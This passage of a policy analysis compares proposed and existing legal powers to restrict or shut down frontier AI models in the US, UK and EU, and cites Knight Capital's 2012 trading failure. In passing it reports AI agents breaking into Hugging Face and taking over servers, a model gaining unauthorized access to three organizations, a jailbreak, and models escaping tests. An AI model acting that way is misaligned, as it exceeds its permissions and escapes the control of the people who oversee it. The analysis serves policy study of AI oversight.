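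The Act also would not stop the government from repeating what it did. The bill adds a section to the Homeland Security Act and places no limits on export controls. If the secretary of homeland security found that no covered incident had occurred, the Commerce Department could try the same trade powers again. To prevent the kind of improvisation Lieu objected to, Congress would have to both create a better power and limit the use of export law against hosted models.

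Congress could also add safeguard failure as a fifth kind of incident. The definition might require evidence that a jailbreak gives users a dangerous ability they could not easily get from another model. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would not have met that requirement. A universal jailbreak of Mythos-level hacking abilities might well have, and officials could then have acted before criminals used it.

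### Order first, hearing later

Under the Act, a company would have to obey an emergency order before anyone outside the government had examined the grounds for it. The company would get a hearing before paying a $2 million fine, but not before a shutdown that could cost it far more. Its quickest appeal would go to the official who issued the order.

This would matter most when the facts were in dispute. In June, the government and Anthropic looked at the same jailbreak and disagreed about whether it was dangerous. A secretary who had misunderstood the evidence could reject the company's petition by not answering it, leaving customers without the model. A dishonest secretary could use the same procedure to punish a company for political reasons, and the company might need weeks in court to prove it. The report to Congress offers some protection, but it has no deadline, so it could arrive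 after the damage was done.

The case for acting before a hearing is also strong. At Hugging Face, the agents went from their first access to control of several groups of servers within about a day. A five-day hearing before any order would have been useless against an intrusion that fast. A company that has preserved its model can also restart it after a wrongful shutdown, but nobody can undo deaths caused by waiting. This second argument is weaker for a model that hospitals or power companies depend on, because stopping it could also kill people.

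Under the bill, a company could wait 15 days before reporting a covered incident, even one that put lives in immediate danger. California's SB 53 allows only 24 hours in such cases. If Congress wants the secretary to be able to act within hours, it should require companies to report the most urgent incidents within hours.

The need for speed justifies a quick first order, but not one that lasts indefinitely. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. An emergency AI order could work similarly. The government would have to give written reasons within a day or two and get a judge's approval to continue the order, and neither requirement would delay the first response.

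Even without these changes, the Act would give companies more protection than Anthropic had in June. The bill names the official responsible, lists the grounds for an order and provides a direct route to an appeals court. Anthropic had asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The Act would create a statutory process, but it sets no standard of proof, so the secretary would largely decide the technical facts. With a 14-day limit, an order issued on June 12 would have expired on June 26, the day Commerce let approved organizations return to Mythos 5. The government would have had to show a judge its evidence to keep Fable 5 offline any longer.

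## Rival American and British proposals on who may order a shutdown

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security would decide whether to stop a model, and a judge would review the decision only if the company sued afterward. Other proposals from 2026 would have the Commerce Department, a judge or government ministers decide, and one would leave the decision to the developer. The proposals also differ on how much proof an order needs and whether it should be directed at the developer or at the data center running the model.

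| Proposal | Who decides | Where the stop applies | When a court comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Secretary of commerce | A developer's training, release or internal use of a model | After a final order, which can come up to 45 days after the first one |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Release or use of a model | Before any order |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | Nowhere; officials test a model before release but cannot block it | After harm, through liability claims |
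| British amendment | Ministers | A data center and the AI systems in it | After an order |

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill was referred to committee on July 23, the same day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. LawAI, a legal research group, traces the Act to a discussion draft. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Trahan cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos as a reason for joining him.

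Most of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) concerns published safety plans, audits and incident reports. Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." This means a present or impending risk, both foreseeable and material, that the model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things:

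- The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that is not publicly available.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The secretary could therefore act before anyone was hurt and against misuse by people, two points on which the AI Kill Switch Act is weak. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power also covers any developer, whatever its revenue, that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It extends to models that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face.

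The secretary could apply an order to the whole model or only to particular people, purposes or channels of access. The secretary could also forbid a company to offer a model without specified safeguards. Officials could have used that power to require a filter for the Fable 5 jailbreak, which they had no obvious way to do under export law.

The bill would require the secretary to lift any part of an order that is no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk. This comes close to requiring the mildest measure that would work, though the bill doesn't explicitly require that. A company could apply at any time to have part of an order lifted and would get a written answer within 14 days. Each order would also have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require such criteria.

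The bill's main omission is a requirement that developers build and test a way to stop a model. They would have to publish a plan for responding to critical safety incidents, but the secretary might still order a partial restriction that a company had no way to carry out. The AI Kill Switch Act is stronger on this point.

### How much the secretary would have to prove

The secretary could first issue a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice beforehand and a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. The secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it.

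The company would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the department would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the department would have to show the company all the information behind the order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supported it. The bill does not define adequate evidence, and the secretary could choose the hearing officer. This process is still considerably better for the company than a petition that fails if the secretary does not respond within five days.

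A provisional order would expire after 45 days at most, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A final order would require a written finding that states its factual basis. The order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. If the department had published methods for judging the danger, it would have to apply them before making a finding. Awkwardly, this requirement would not apply if the department had published no methods.

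Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. A judge could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. In practice, the judge would ask whether the secretary's reasoning was defensible on the evidence, which is an easier test for the government to meet than persuading the judge that the danger was real.

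The 45-day period is the weakest part of the procedure. Commerce withdrew its June controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, so under the FRONTIER Act a similar order could have begun and ended without a judge examining the evidence. A secretary who expected to lose in court could let the provisional order run for all 45 days and never issue a final one. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least let a company go to an appeals court immediately.

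The definition of catastrophic risk would also have complicated Anthropic's defense. The company's best argument in June was that less capable models could find the same software flaws. The bill excludes publicly accessible information, but only if it is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic would have done better to stress that the flaws were already known, or to argue that help from a model anyone can download counts as publicly available. The government would have had to connect the jailbreak to a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It did not make that connection publicly.

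### Whether officials could still use export law

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop any other action taken on those grounds. The AI Kill Switch Act has no equivalent provision.

However, the restriction depends on the reason for the action. Officials could cite concerns about access by a foreign military and use export law as before. They might even prefer this when their evidence was weak, since a danger too small to count as catastrophic would fall outside the FRONTIER Act and its procedural protections. Congress could close this gap by barring any use of export law against hosted models, except for transfers of the weights.

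The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both unchanged. The FRONTIER Act would bar any other law from authorizing an order on catastrophic-risk grounds unless that law expressly mentioned the act's emergency section, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not. A company might therefore argue that an order from the secretary of homeland security was unenforceable. Congress could prevent that dispute by adding a sentence to either bill.

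The House of Representatives text would override state rules on developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would probably leave state shutdown duties in place, because a requirement like the one in SB 1047, that a developer be able to stop its own model, doesn't obviously belong to any of these categories.

### Where the evidence would come from

The secretary can use an emergency power only after hearing about the emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred, and within 24 hours to law enforcement if it put lives in immediate danger. These incidents include stolen model weights and any loss of control, even if nobody has been harmed. The AI Kill Switch Act allows developers 15 days to report.

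The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private evaluator licensed by the government. The evaluator would report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. Three days is a long time for a danger already judged imminent, but the secretary would get an assessment from someone other than the developer.

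Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wants it to do more before an emergency begins. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he sought new language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in and pushed for a committee to take up the bill in September. The secretary's power to restrict internal use helps only once someone has noticed the danger, and in July OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible until more than a week after the break-in. A requirement to isolate dangerous models during tests could add important protection because it would apply from the start.

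The bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Even committee approval would not have brought it close to passage. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by September 17.

### Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would allow a model to be stopped if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) specifies that the injuries must be severe, and that the power covers the use of a model as well as its release. The threshold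 is close to the FRONTIER Act's, and the main difference is who decides whether it has been met.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington for a shutdown order and make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would therefore have to be persuaded that the model was dangerous, whereas a judge under the FRONTIER Act would mostly check whether the secretary had been reasonable.

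The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. The omission probably matters less than it seems, because the government's whole case would be about that harm. But in a close case, an instruction to weigh only the harm of a shutdown could lead the judge to rule for the developer.

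Calvin's other, stronger objection is that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order than it is today, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. If the federal government failed to act, out of caution or political friendship with the company, a state could not step in. The Commerce Department would also have no power to set standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. The judge might therefore have to choose between the government's experts and an evaluator the company had picked because it was lenient.

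The draft has some advantages over the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, though very critical of the draft overall, says it has good provisions on companies' security and ways to handle containment failures and the risks of automated AI research.

Anthropic had taken a different position in June, in a policy framework published two days before the export-control order and covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the framework proposed a testing regime modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. Under the draft, the government could still block a model with a court-approved order, but with much more difficulty. Hashim attributes the change to the administration's treatment of the company. That is plausible, and it would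 mean the draft was written with one kind of mistake in mind, a wrongful order against a company like Anthropic.

Anthropic promised revisions after the leak, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

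### OpenAI's blueprint puts the check before release

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2, 2026 would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models before release. But Khan points out that the center could not block a model that did badly. The developer could also release a model if the center had not finished evaluating it by a set deadline. The evaluation would give officials and the public useful information, and a company might hesitate to ignore a bad result, but no one would have the authority to stop the company from selling the model.

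The blueprint's main sanction is liability. A company would be responsible for severe harm, and following the rules would not automatically exempt it. This could make a company more willing to withdraw a dangerous model, because each day of delay might add to what it owed. Khan notes that the blueprint states liability only as a principle, without a workable standard, and never defines "severe risk." Liability is also a poor substitute for a shutdown order when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay.

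The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would instead prohibit superintelligent systems and those with listed warning signs, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

### Stopping a model at the data center

A proposed amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give ministers power over data centers and the AI systems running in them. It would also require shutdown equipment and drills, and allow a challenge in the High Court.

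A data center houses servers and supplies them with power, cooling and network connections. Its operator can cut the power or disconnect the network without help from the company whose model is running there. If the operator also manages the servers, as cloud companies do, it can switch off one customer's machines and leave the rest running. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to do this.

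The method's main advantage is that it works when the developer is unwilling or unable to act, as O'Brien and colleagues noted of cloud companies. It works even on leaked and open-weight copies, as long as somebody knows where they are running.

The disadvantage is that cutting a building's power stops everything in it, which may include hospital records, payment systems and the websites of thousands of businesses. A landlord that only rents out space and electricity may not know which of its tenants' servers run the model. A single master switch would recreate the all-or-nothing problem of SB 1047 on a larger scale. Separate power and network controls for the machines that run AI would avoid most of this damage.

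Geography also limits the method. A frontier model usually runs in several data centers, and if one shuts down, the developer's software may automatically send requests to another. If British ministers switched off every copy in Britain, people there could still use the model on servers abroad. To prevent that, the developer or a foreign government would have to cooperate, or Britain would have to block network access to the model within its borders.

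Drills would help with some of these problems. An operator could measure how long a shutdown takes, test whether it can identify the right machines, and check that other customers' backups work. It could practice on one part of a building at a time, after moving important services elsewhere, so that a mistake would not cause a real outage. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act would require companies to run drills like these.

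### One emergency, with the order first and with the judge first

Whether a judge should approve a shutdown order beforehand depends on how much harm could occur while the judge decides. Suppose a water company finds late on a Friday that someone has changed the chemical dosing at one of its plants. Staff correct it before anyone drinks the water. By midnight, investigators have evidence that the attackers used a hosted frontier model and that the model is adapting the attack for 30 other plants. The developer blocks the attackers' accounts, but they open new ones. The developer's engineers doubt that the model contributed much.

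| Time | Order first, as in the FRONTIER Act | Judge first, as in Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight | Officials receive the evidence | Officials receive the evidence |
| 3 a.m. | The secretary bars requests about industrial control software, except from approved water companies | Government lawyers begin to write the petition and look for expert witnesses |
| 5 a.m. | The developer has a crude filter running | The lawyers are still writing |
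| 9 a.m. | The filter stays on | Commerce files the petition |
| Noon | The attackers strike a second plant without the model's help | The attackers strike a second plant with a version of the attack that the model has finished |
| 2 p.m. | The filter stays on | The judge hears both sides |
| 8 p.m. | The filter stays on | The judge grants the order |
| 10 p.m. | The filter stays on | The developer has the filter running |

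These times are guesses, and the judge's is fairly optimistic because it assumes a judge can master an unfamiliar technical dispute in an afternoon. Even so, the model keeps helping the attackers for 17 hours longer. If it really is adapting the attack, the attackers could poison several towns instead of one.

Suppose the engineers are right and the attackers relied on an ordinary hacking tool. If a judge must rule before the order takes effect, the government loses on Saturday evening and nobody's service changes. If the order takes effect first, the filter does no good but may stay in place for up to 45 days before a court can review it. During that time, programmers who maintain factory equipment lose a useful tool, and small water companies missing from the approved list lose help checking their defenses.

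The British approach would be quick but clumsy in this case. A minister could have an operator that had practised the shutdown switch off the model's machines before dawn, but the attackers could carry on if the model also ran abroad. The water companies and all other users would lose the model. If the operator could not isolate the right machines, the shutdown might also disable the systems those companies use to monitor their plants.

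If a restriction is narrow and the developer can easily reverse it, it is clearly better to act before getting a judge's approval, because people may die if a filter comes too late, whereas a mistaken one inconveniences some people for a few days. Before completely shutting down a model that hospitals and power companies use, an official should probably need a judge's approval, perhaps by telephone within an hour or two, on the lower standard of proof that judges already use for search warrants.

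A narrow restriction could work like a temporary restraining order, expiring after about three days unless a judge extended it. In the example, the filter would still be running at 5 a.m., and a judge would examine the evidence by Tuesday. The government would need the same lawyers and experts as under Anthropic's draft, but they could prepare the case while the restriction was in force.

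## European Union powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Unlike the American and British proposals, the European Union's AI Act is in force. Since August 2026 it has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to have a frontier model taken off the market in all 27 member countries. The Act's shutdown powers are spread across several articles rather than set out in a single provision, and the articles differ in who can act, what is stopped and when they apply.

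They also treat models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model is something like GPT-5.6 Sol, while an AI system is a product, such as ChatGPT or a program that screens job applicants, that contains a model.

| Provision | Who acts | What stops | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, the "stop" button | The person overseeing a system | One customer's high-risk system | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
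| Article 20, corrective action | The company that supplies the system | A high-risk system that breaks the rules | The same dates |
| Article 79 | National authorities, or the Commission's AI Office for some systems | An AI system on the market | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 93 | The Commission | A general-purpose model | August 2, 2026 |

### Stopping a high-risk system

High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, grade students or help run critical infrastructure, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can use a "stop" button or something similar to bring them to a halt "in a safe state."

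The safe state addresses the danger of stopping a system abruptly, which SB 1047 barely touched. If a system at a water plant loses power halfway through an adjustment, it might leave a valve open, so its maker may have to design it to close the valve and hand control to the operators before it stops. But the button stops only the system that the person pressing it is using, and the underlying model keeps running for everyone else.

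Under Article 20, if the company that supplies the system has reason to think it breaks the Act, the company must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate," and tell its distributors and, where relevant, its customers. This comes close to a duty to stop without waiting for an order, although the company chooses among the four responses.

According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, a national authority with sufficient reason to think a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act, the company has at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company does too little, the authority must restrict the system or remove it from the national market. Other member countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system does something the Act bans outright.

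### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The requirements for a "stop" button and corrective action were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems with listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they postponed the rules because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities.

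Systems already on the market on those dates will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring program that goes on sale in 2026 might therefore never need a "stop" button.

Article 79 kept its original date, but the postponement weakens it too. An authority generally has to find that a system breaks the Act before using this procedure, and most of the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. For now, national authorities can enforce little except the bans and the transparency rules.

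The Omnibus strengthened the law in one respect by making the AI Office solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, and for AI within the largest online platforms. The office, which is the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI, can have these systems withdrawn or recalled and impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. National authorities remain responsible for most systems used in critical infrastructure and regulated products.

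Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned companies from supplying AI systems that readily produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the company has adequate safeguards and corrects misuse that people report. If xAI left Grok's separate app without such safeguards today, as it did in January, the AI Office could order the company to add them.

### Recalling something that nobody can send back

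Article 93 is the most important provision for frontier models. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate," request that a developer:

- comply with its duties on matters such as documentation and copyright;
- put mitigation measures in place, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk;
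- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

A systemic risk is, roughly, a large-scale harm that the most capable models could spread across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. The Commission can fine a company that refuses a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

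The Act takes its definitions of withdrawal and recall, which AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* reproduces, from the law on ordinary products. Withdrawal means keeping a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting back products that customers already have, taking them out of service or disabling them. Both definitions refer to AI systems rather than models, so their exact meaning for a model is unsettled.

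Customers cannot return a hosted model in a recall, because they never receive a copy of it. The most sensible reading is that withdrawal stops new customers from signing up, while recall also cuts off existing ones. But a developer arguably supplies a hosted model again each time the model answers a request, in which case withdrawal alone would cut off everyone. If the Commission ordered a withdrawal, a hospital already using the model would keep access under the first reading but lose it under the second, so the Commission would need to specify which it meant.

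Both measures concern only the EU market, so neither amounts to a shutdown. The developer could comply and keep running the model elsewhere, and an agent on an American server could still attack a hospital in Germany. A European request would depend on where the company offers its model, whereas the June export-control order depended on users' nationality. The company could probably comply by blocking European accounts and internet addresses, even though some people would get around the block.

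A recall would not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

### Reporting deadlines that depend on the harm

The Commission must know about a danger before it can act on it. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay," and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission reports that most relevant developers have signed it.

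| Incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

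The reporting deadlines mostly shorten as the incident grows more serious, but the deadline for a security breach is shorter than the one for a death. This makes sense if the aim is to limit further harm, because someone who has stolen a model's weights can use them at once, while reporting a death cannot undo it. The order works badly when the death is the first of many, for example if someone has used a model to make a pathogen. The Code would be better with a rule like SB 53's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to life.

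Still, the Code is much stricter than the AI Kill Switch Act, which sets a flat 15-day deadline. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, so a five-day deadline would have expired on July 25.

Signatories also promise to act without being asked if they no longer consider a model's systemic risks acceptable, by adding safeguards or by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model as necessary. This promise resembles the voluntary safety policies described earlier, except that the Commission can ask whether the company kept it.

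### One model, from warning to fine

Suppose a company releases a hosted model in March, and in June scientists on the independent expert panel that advises the AI Office find that it can guide an amateur through an attack on a regional power grid. No such attack has happened yet. The scientists send the office a formal alert.

The legal limits below come from the Act and its procedural rules. The likely times are rough guesses because the Commission has never completed the process.

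| Step | Legal limit | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office questions the company and asks for documents | The Commission sets it | 2 to 4 weeks |
| The office gets access to the model and evaluates it | The Commission sets the deadline for access | 1 to 3 months |
| The two sides hold a structured dialogue about remedies | None; this step is optional | 2 to 6 weeks |
| The company comments on the planned measure | At least 10 working days, unless the case is urgent | 2 to 3 weeks |
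| The Commission makes its request | None | Days |
| If the company refuses, the Commission sends preliminary findings and then imposes a fine | At least 21 days to answer the findings | 6 months to 2 years |

The evaluation is probably the strongest part of the process. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before evaluating a model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets testers ask for the model's weights, its source code and the same level of access as the company's own staff. They can also have the company turn off logs that would show what they were testing. If the company disputed the danger, both sides would have test results to use as evidence.

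In the structured dialogue, the company might offer to filter questions about grid equipment and give only approved power companies access to the unfiltered model. The Commission could make that offer binding and close the case. Most cases will probably end this way, because the company keeps its product on sale and the Commission avoids a lawsuit. If the filter later failed, the Commission could reopen the case.

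If the company offered nothing, the Commission could request the filter or, going further, withdrawal of the model. The company would normally get to comment first. A recital that Springlex reproduces gives model developers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks, including the 10 working days in the table.

A company that refused could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million cap applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The company that refused would have at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft rules described by CMS, another law firm.

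If these guesses are right, the Commission would make its request between two and a half and six months after the alert. A fine could take another two years, and the model might stay on sale throughout. The Act lets the AI Office impose daily penalties over AI systems, but Article 101, which covers models, provides only for fines. If the company had built its own chatbot on the model, the AI Office could put pressure on the company faster by acting against the chatbot.

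### Where the response is graded

The Commission can choose from more responses than Article 93 explicitly lists. "Mitigation measures" could include throttling the model, restricting its capabilities or rolling it back, and "restrict" could mean limiting the model to certain customers. Fines also depend on how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted.

The Act doesn't specify how severe or immediate a danger must be before the Commission moves from mitigation to withdrawal, or from withdrawal to recall. Read literally, Article 93 sets a stricter condition for mitigation than for recall. The Commission needs an evaluation and a serious, substantiated concern before it can request mitigation of a systemic risk, while a recall request need only be "necessary and appropriate." The drafters almost certainly didn't mean to make recall easier, and a court might well expect comparable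 evidence for it.

The general principle of proportionality in EU law fills much of this gap by requiring EU institutions to choose the least burdensome measure that would work. This requirement is closer to Lieu's description of the AI Kill Switch Act than anything in the bill. If a filter would have stopped the grid attacks, the company could challenge a recall in the EU's courts. However, the principle doesn't help an official who has to decide quickly whether a filter would work.

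### What the Commission has done so far

As of early December 2026, no public report describes the Commission restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model under the Act. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

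When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on September 11, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary." In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the EU AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

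*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of models that escape a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market, so it may not cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. A recall would also have no effect on a model that was never on sale.

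The Commission has clearer authority over GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, because OpenAI sold it. The Commission could ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed and reduced that model's risks. The AI Kill Switch Act's coverage of internal models is similarly weak, so neither law clearly covers the best-known case of agents escaping control.

The EU also cannot yet use these powers on some older models. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act*.

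### Whether the Commission could act in an emergency

The European process gives companies more protection than the AI Kill Switch Act would. A developer normally sees the concerns, gets time to answer them and can offer a remedy before it loses access to the market. But the process may be too slow for an emergency. OpenAI's agents needed about a day to take over servers at Hugging Face, and the AI Office would have had time to do little more than write its first letter.

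Limited staffing is another reason to doubt enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. Each frontier developer has far more people working on its models. The Digital Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources but does not quantify them.

The first part of the Commission's answer is that it should rarely have to start from nothing. The AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since 2025 and says it prefers to try these before using its formal powers. Because of this regular contact, officials should already know how a company's safeguards work and whom to call outside office hours. This is reasonable for a cooperative company, and most companies would probably prefer to fix a serious danger themselves. It is less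 reassuring when a company disputes the danger, as Anthropic did in June.

The Commission can also order interim measures, a power that took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the developer appears on first inspection to have broken the Act.

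In the power-grid example, the Commission could argue that the developer had failed in its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and issue the order within days. That argument would be harder to make if the developer had tested the model carefully and nobody had foreseen the weakness, because a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law. The Commission would then have to rely on Article 93. In principle, that could also be quick, since the dialogue is optional and the Commission can skip the hearing in an urgent case.

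The Act doesn't mention interim measures for models. The Commission created the power in its own procedural rules, and a company could argue that the Commission had no authority to do so. Article 101 doesn't list defying an interim order as an offense, although the Commission could still fine the company for the underlying infringement. The rules set no time limit for interim orders, so one based on a first impression could last for months unless a court suspended it.

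The Commission could therefore probably act within days if it had good evidence and was willing to take the legal risk. It is unclear whether the company could comply as quickly. The Act will eventually give customers using high-risk systems a "stop" button, but no article explicitly requires the developer of a general-purpose model to build and test a way of withdrawing it. The Commission could start by asking developers whether they have done so in its next round of information requests. Any developer that has rehearsed a withdrawal could answer in a paragraph.

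## Kill switches and circuit breakers in financial markets

Since 2018 the EU has explicitly required a kill switch at trading firms whose programs send orders to exchanges faster than anyone can follow. It does not require one of AI model developers. O'Brien and colleagues cited stock exchanges as an industry with automatic shutdowns, and markets have used these shutdowns often enough that there is a record of their use.

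### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its order routers, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, malfunctioned. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

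In the preceding days, Knight had installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an order marker that had once activated Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had retested the feature afterward. When marked orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg therefore kept trading on orders it had already filled.

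In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, which Knight would have passed in about a second at that morning's average rate. But the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

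Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so the router kept trading while staff looked for the fault. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers began to malfunction too. This was in effect a rollback, and it failed because the earlier version contained the fault.

If Knight had disconnected the router first, its customers would have gone without service for part of the morning, but the losses would have stopped before anyone understood the cause. The SEC concluded that technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. xAI's staff faced a similar choice in July 2025, when they began investigating antisemitic posts by Grok while Grok was still running.

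### What trading firms must be able to do

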